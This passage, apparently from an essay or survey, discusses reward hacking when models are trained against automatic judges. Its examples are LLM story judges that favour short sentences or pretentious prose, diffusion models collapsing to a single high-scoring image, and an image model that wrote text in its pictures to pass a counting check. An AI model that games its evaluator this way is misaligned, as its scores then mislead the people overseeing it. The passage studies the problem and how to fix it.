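A judge model can overrate a kind of writing even before anyone trains a model on its scores. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories from models that reason before answering with stories from models that don't. Its judge had agreed fairly well with people on an earlier set of stories (a correlation of 0.65). On 60 new pairs, the judge gave the reasoning model's story the higher total score 59 times, but seven student readers gave the reasoning models' stories only 55 per cent of their votes. The students somewhat preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o, but gave DeepSeek's reasoning model only 43 per cent of the votes against DeepSeek's older model.

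The judge's engagement scores had a correlation of −0.70 with average sentence length. If short sentences themselves raise the scores, training a model on the judge's scores would produce choppier prose. The readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, so there may be no single ranking for a judge to learn. Training on one consistent score would push a model toward a consensus that these readers did not have.

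Other judges appear to favour machine-written or pretentious prose. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that existing reward models tend to prefer machine-written stories to human-written ones. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the Munich academic Christoph Heilig gave OpenAI's GPT models increasingly far-fetched versions of a simple text, and they consistently rated the "pseudo-literary" nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. This resembles the backward attacks in the evolved fighting games, which scored well in simulation but baffled human players. However, the program that played those games just kept fighting, with no preference for any kind of attack. A language model may have learned its preferences from the same kind of text that the writing model was trained on, so the two could share the same mistakes.

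The judge's taste may not explain all the loss of variety, however. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared stories from different stages of a model's training and found that later stages made the writing more predictable but hardly increased the model's preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge. A judge that neither rewards nor penalizes repetition can still let it through, as the engine's tests did in chess.

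### Pictures that converge

Image generators showed the same problem earlier. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) took its reward from an aesthetic classifier, a network that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. Because the classifier is a network, the training program can calculate how to adjust each of the generator's weights to raise the score, without trial and error. The generator often collapsed to a single high-scoring image.

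The collapse is easy to see in a batch of pictures, but a loss of quality is harder to detect. The researchers therefore also trained the generator on one model of human preferences and tested its pictures with another. Later work uses several measures at once. For example, *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) checks whether pictures still match their prompts, how a separate preference model scores them, and how much they differ from one another.

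The first repair was dropout, which switches off random parts of the classifier each time it scores a picture. Even at a rate of 95 per cent, the pictures still collapsed. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains why. Let r(x, u) be the score of picture x when the random choice of parts is u. Over many steps, training raises the average

r̃(x) = E_u[r(x, u)],

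which is just another fixed score with its own favourite picture. Averaging had the same limit in the tuned space battle, where it removed luck but left the weak player's flaw open to exploitation.

The second fix rewarded pictures for differing from others in the batch. The pictures became more varied, but their aesthetic scores fell and some looked overly stylized. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) took a more practical approach to the same problem. For its examples, the researchers looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before the pictures got worse. This works, but it again requires a person to judge quality.

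Newer methods have done better:

- *GARDO* (2025) multiplies the reward for good pictures by a measure of how unusual they are. Unlike a separate bonus for difference, this doesn't let a bad picture earn points just for being strange.
- *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains on several rewards at once, so that a change that raises one score can't freely damage the qualities that the others measure. It also found that a penalty for drifting from the original model mostly buys time. When runs with and without the penalty reached similar scores, their pictures had similar faults.
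- *Explore or Converge?* (2026) reports that its method largely resists the problem up to an aesthetic score of 7, with a minor decline late in training. When the researchers stopped every method at a score of about 6, theirs ranked first or second on all the other measures.

Stopping every method at the same score is a good test, because otherwise a cautious method can look safe only because it has learned less. The newer results improve on models that converged on one image. But the evidence for this is mostly other automatic scores, which could miss the same problems as the classifier.

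### Blind mutations and trained models

Feng and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search on their chess score, which allows a rare comparison with the trained model on the same task. The search started from ordinary positions, added or removed pieces at random or played a few random moves, and kept the best results. Short runs with few edits produced puzzles that still looked natural. Longer runs with more edits produced much stranger positions, just as more optimization pressure made the trained model's puzzles less realistic. But each run had its own starting position and didn't share results with the others, so a successful puzzle in one run could not take over the rest. Feng and colleagues give no success rates for this search, so it isn't clear which method finds more good puzzles.

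Random edits contain no information about the judge. This was as true of the edit that put a losing condition into Yavalath's ancestors as of the millions that broke the rules of the game description language. A trained model starts with a lot of relevant knowledge, and it can't learn without it. When Feng and colleagues started reinforcement learning from an untrained network, it never produced a valid position, so it received no reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) could predict which flaw in a judge a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model already produced the relevant pattern by how often the judge accepted it.

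A model's prior knowledge can therefore supply exploits that random edits would almost never find. In the 2023 reinforcement learning study, an image model had to draw a given number of animals, and a judge that could read text checked the pictures. The model learned to write text in the picture, which the judge accepted as the right number of animals.

A successful exploit is also harder to remove from a trained model than from an evolutionary archive. A flawed game in an archive occupies one cell, so a designer can delete it and keep the rest. When a model learns an exploit, the weights that produce all its other output change too, which is how "galactic" got into stories on unrelated subjects. To undo this, the designer has to go back to an earlier version of the model and lose whatever else it has learned since.

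The same plasticity helps a model keep finding new puzzles. When Feng and colleagues froze their chess model and only sampled from it, it gradually stopped finding puzzles that were both good and new. When they continued training it and used filters to withhold rewards for repeats, it kept moving on to parts of chess it had not yet explored.

GAVEL falls between the two methods. Its language model could propose sensible rules instead of mutating them blindly, but its weights didn't change in response to the scores, so it didn't become steadily better at exploiting the judge.
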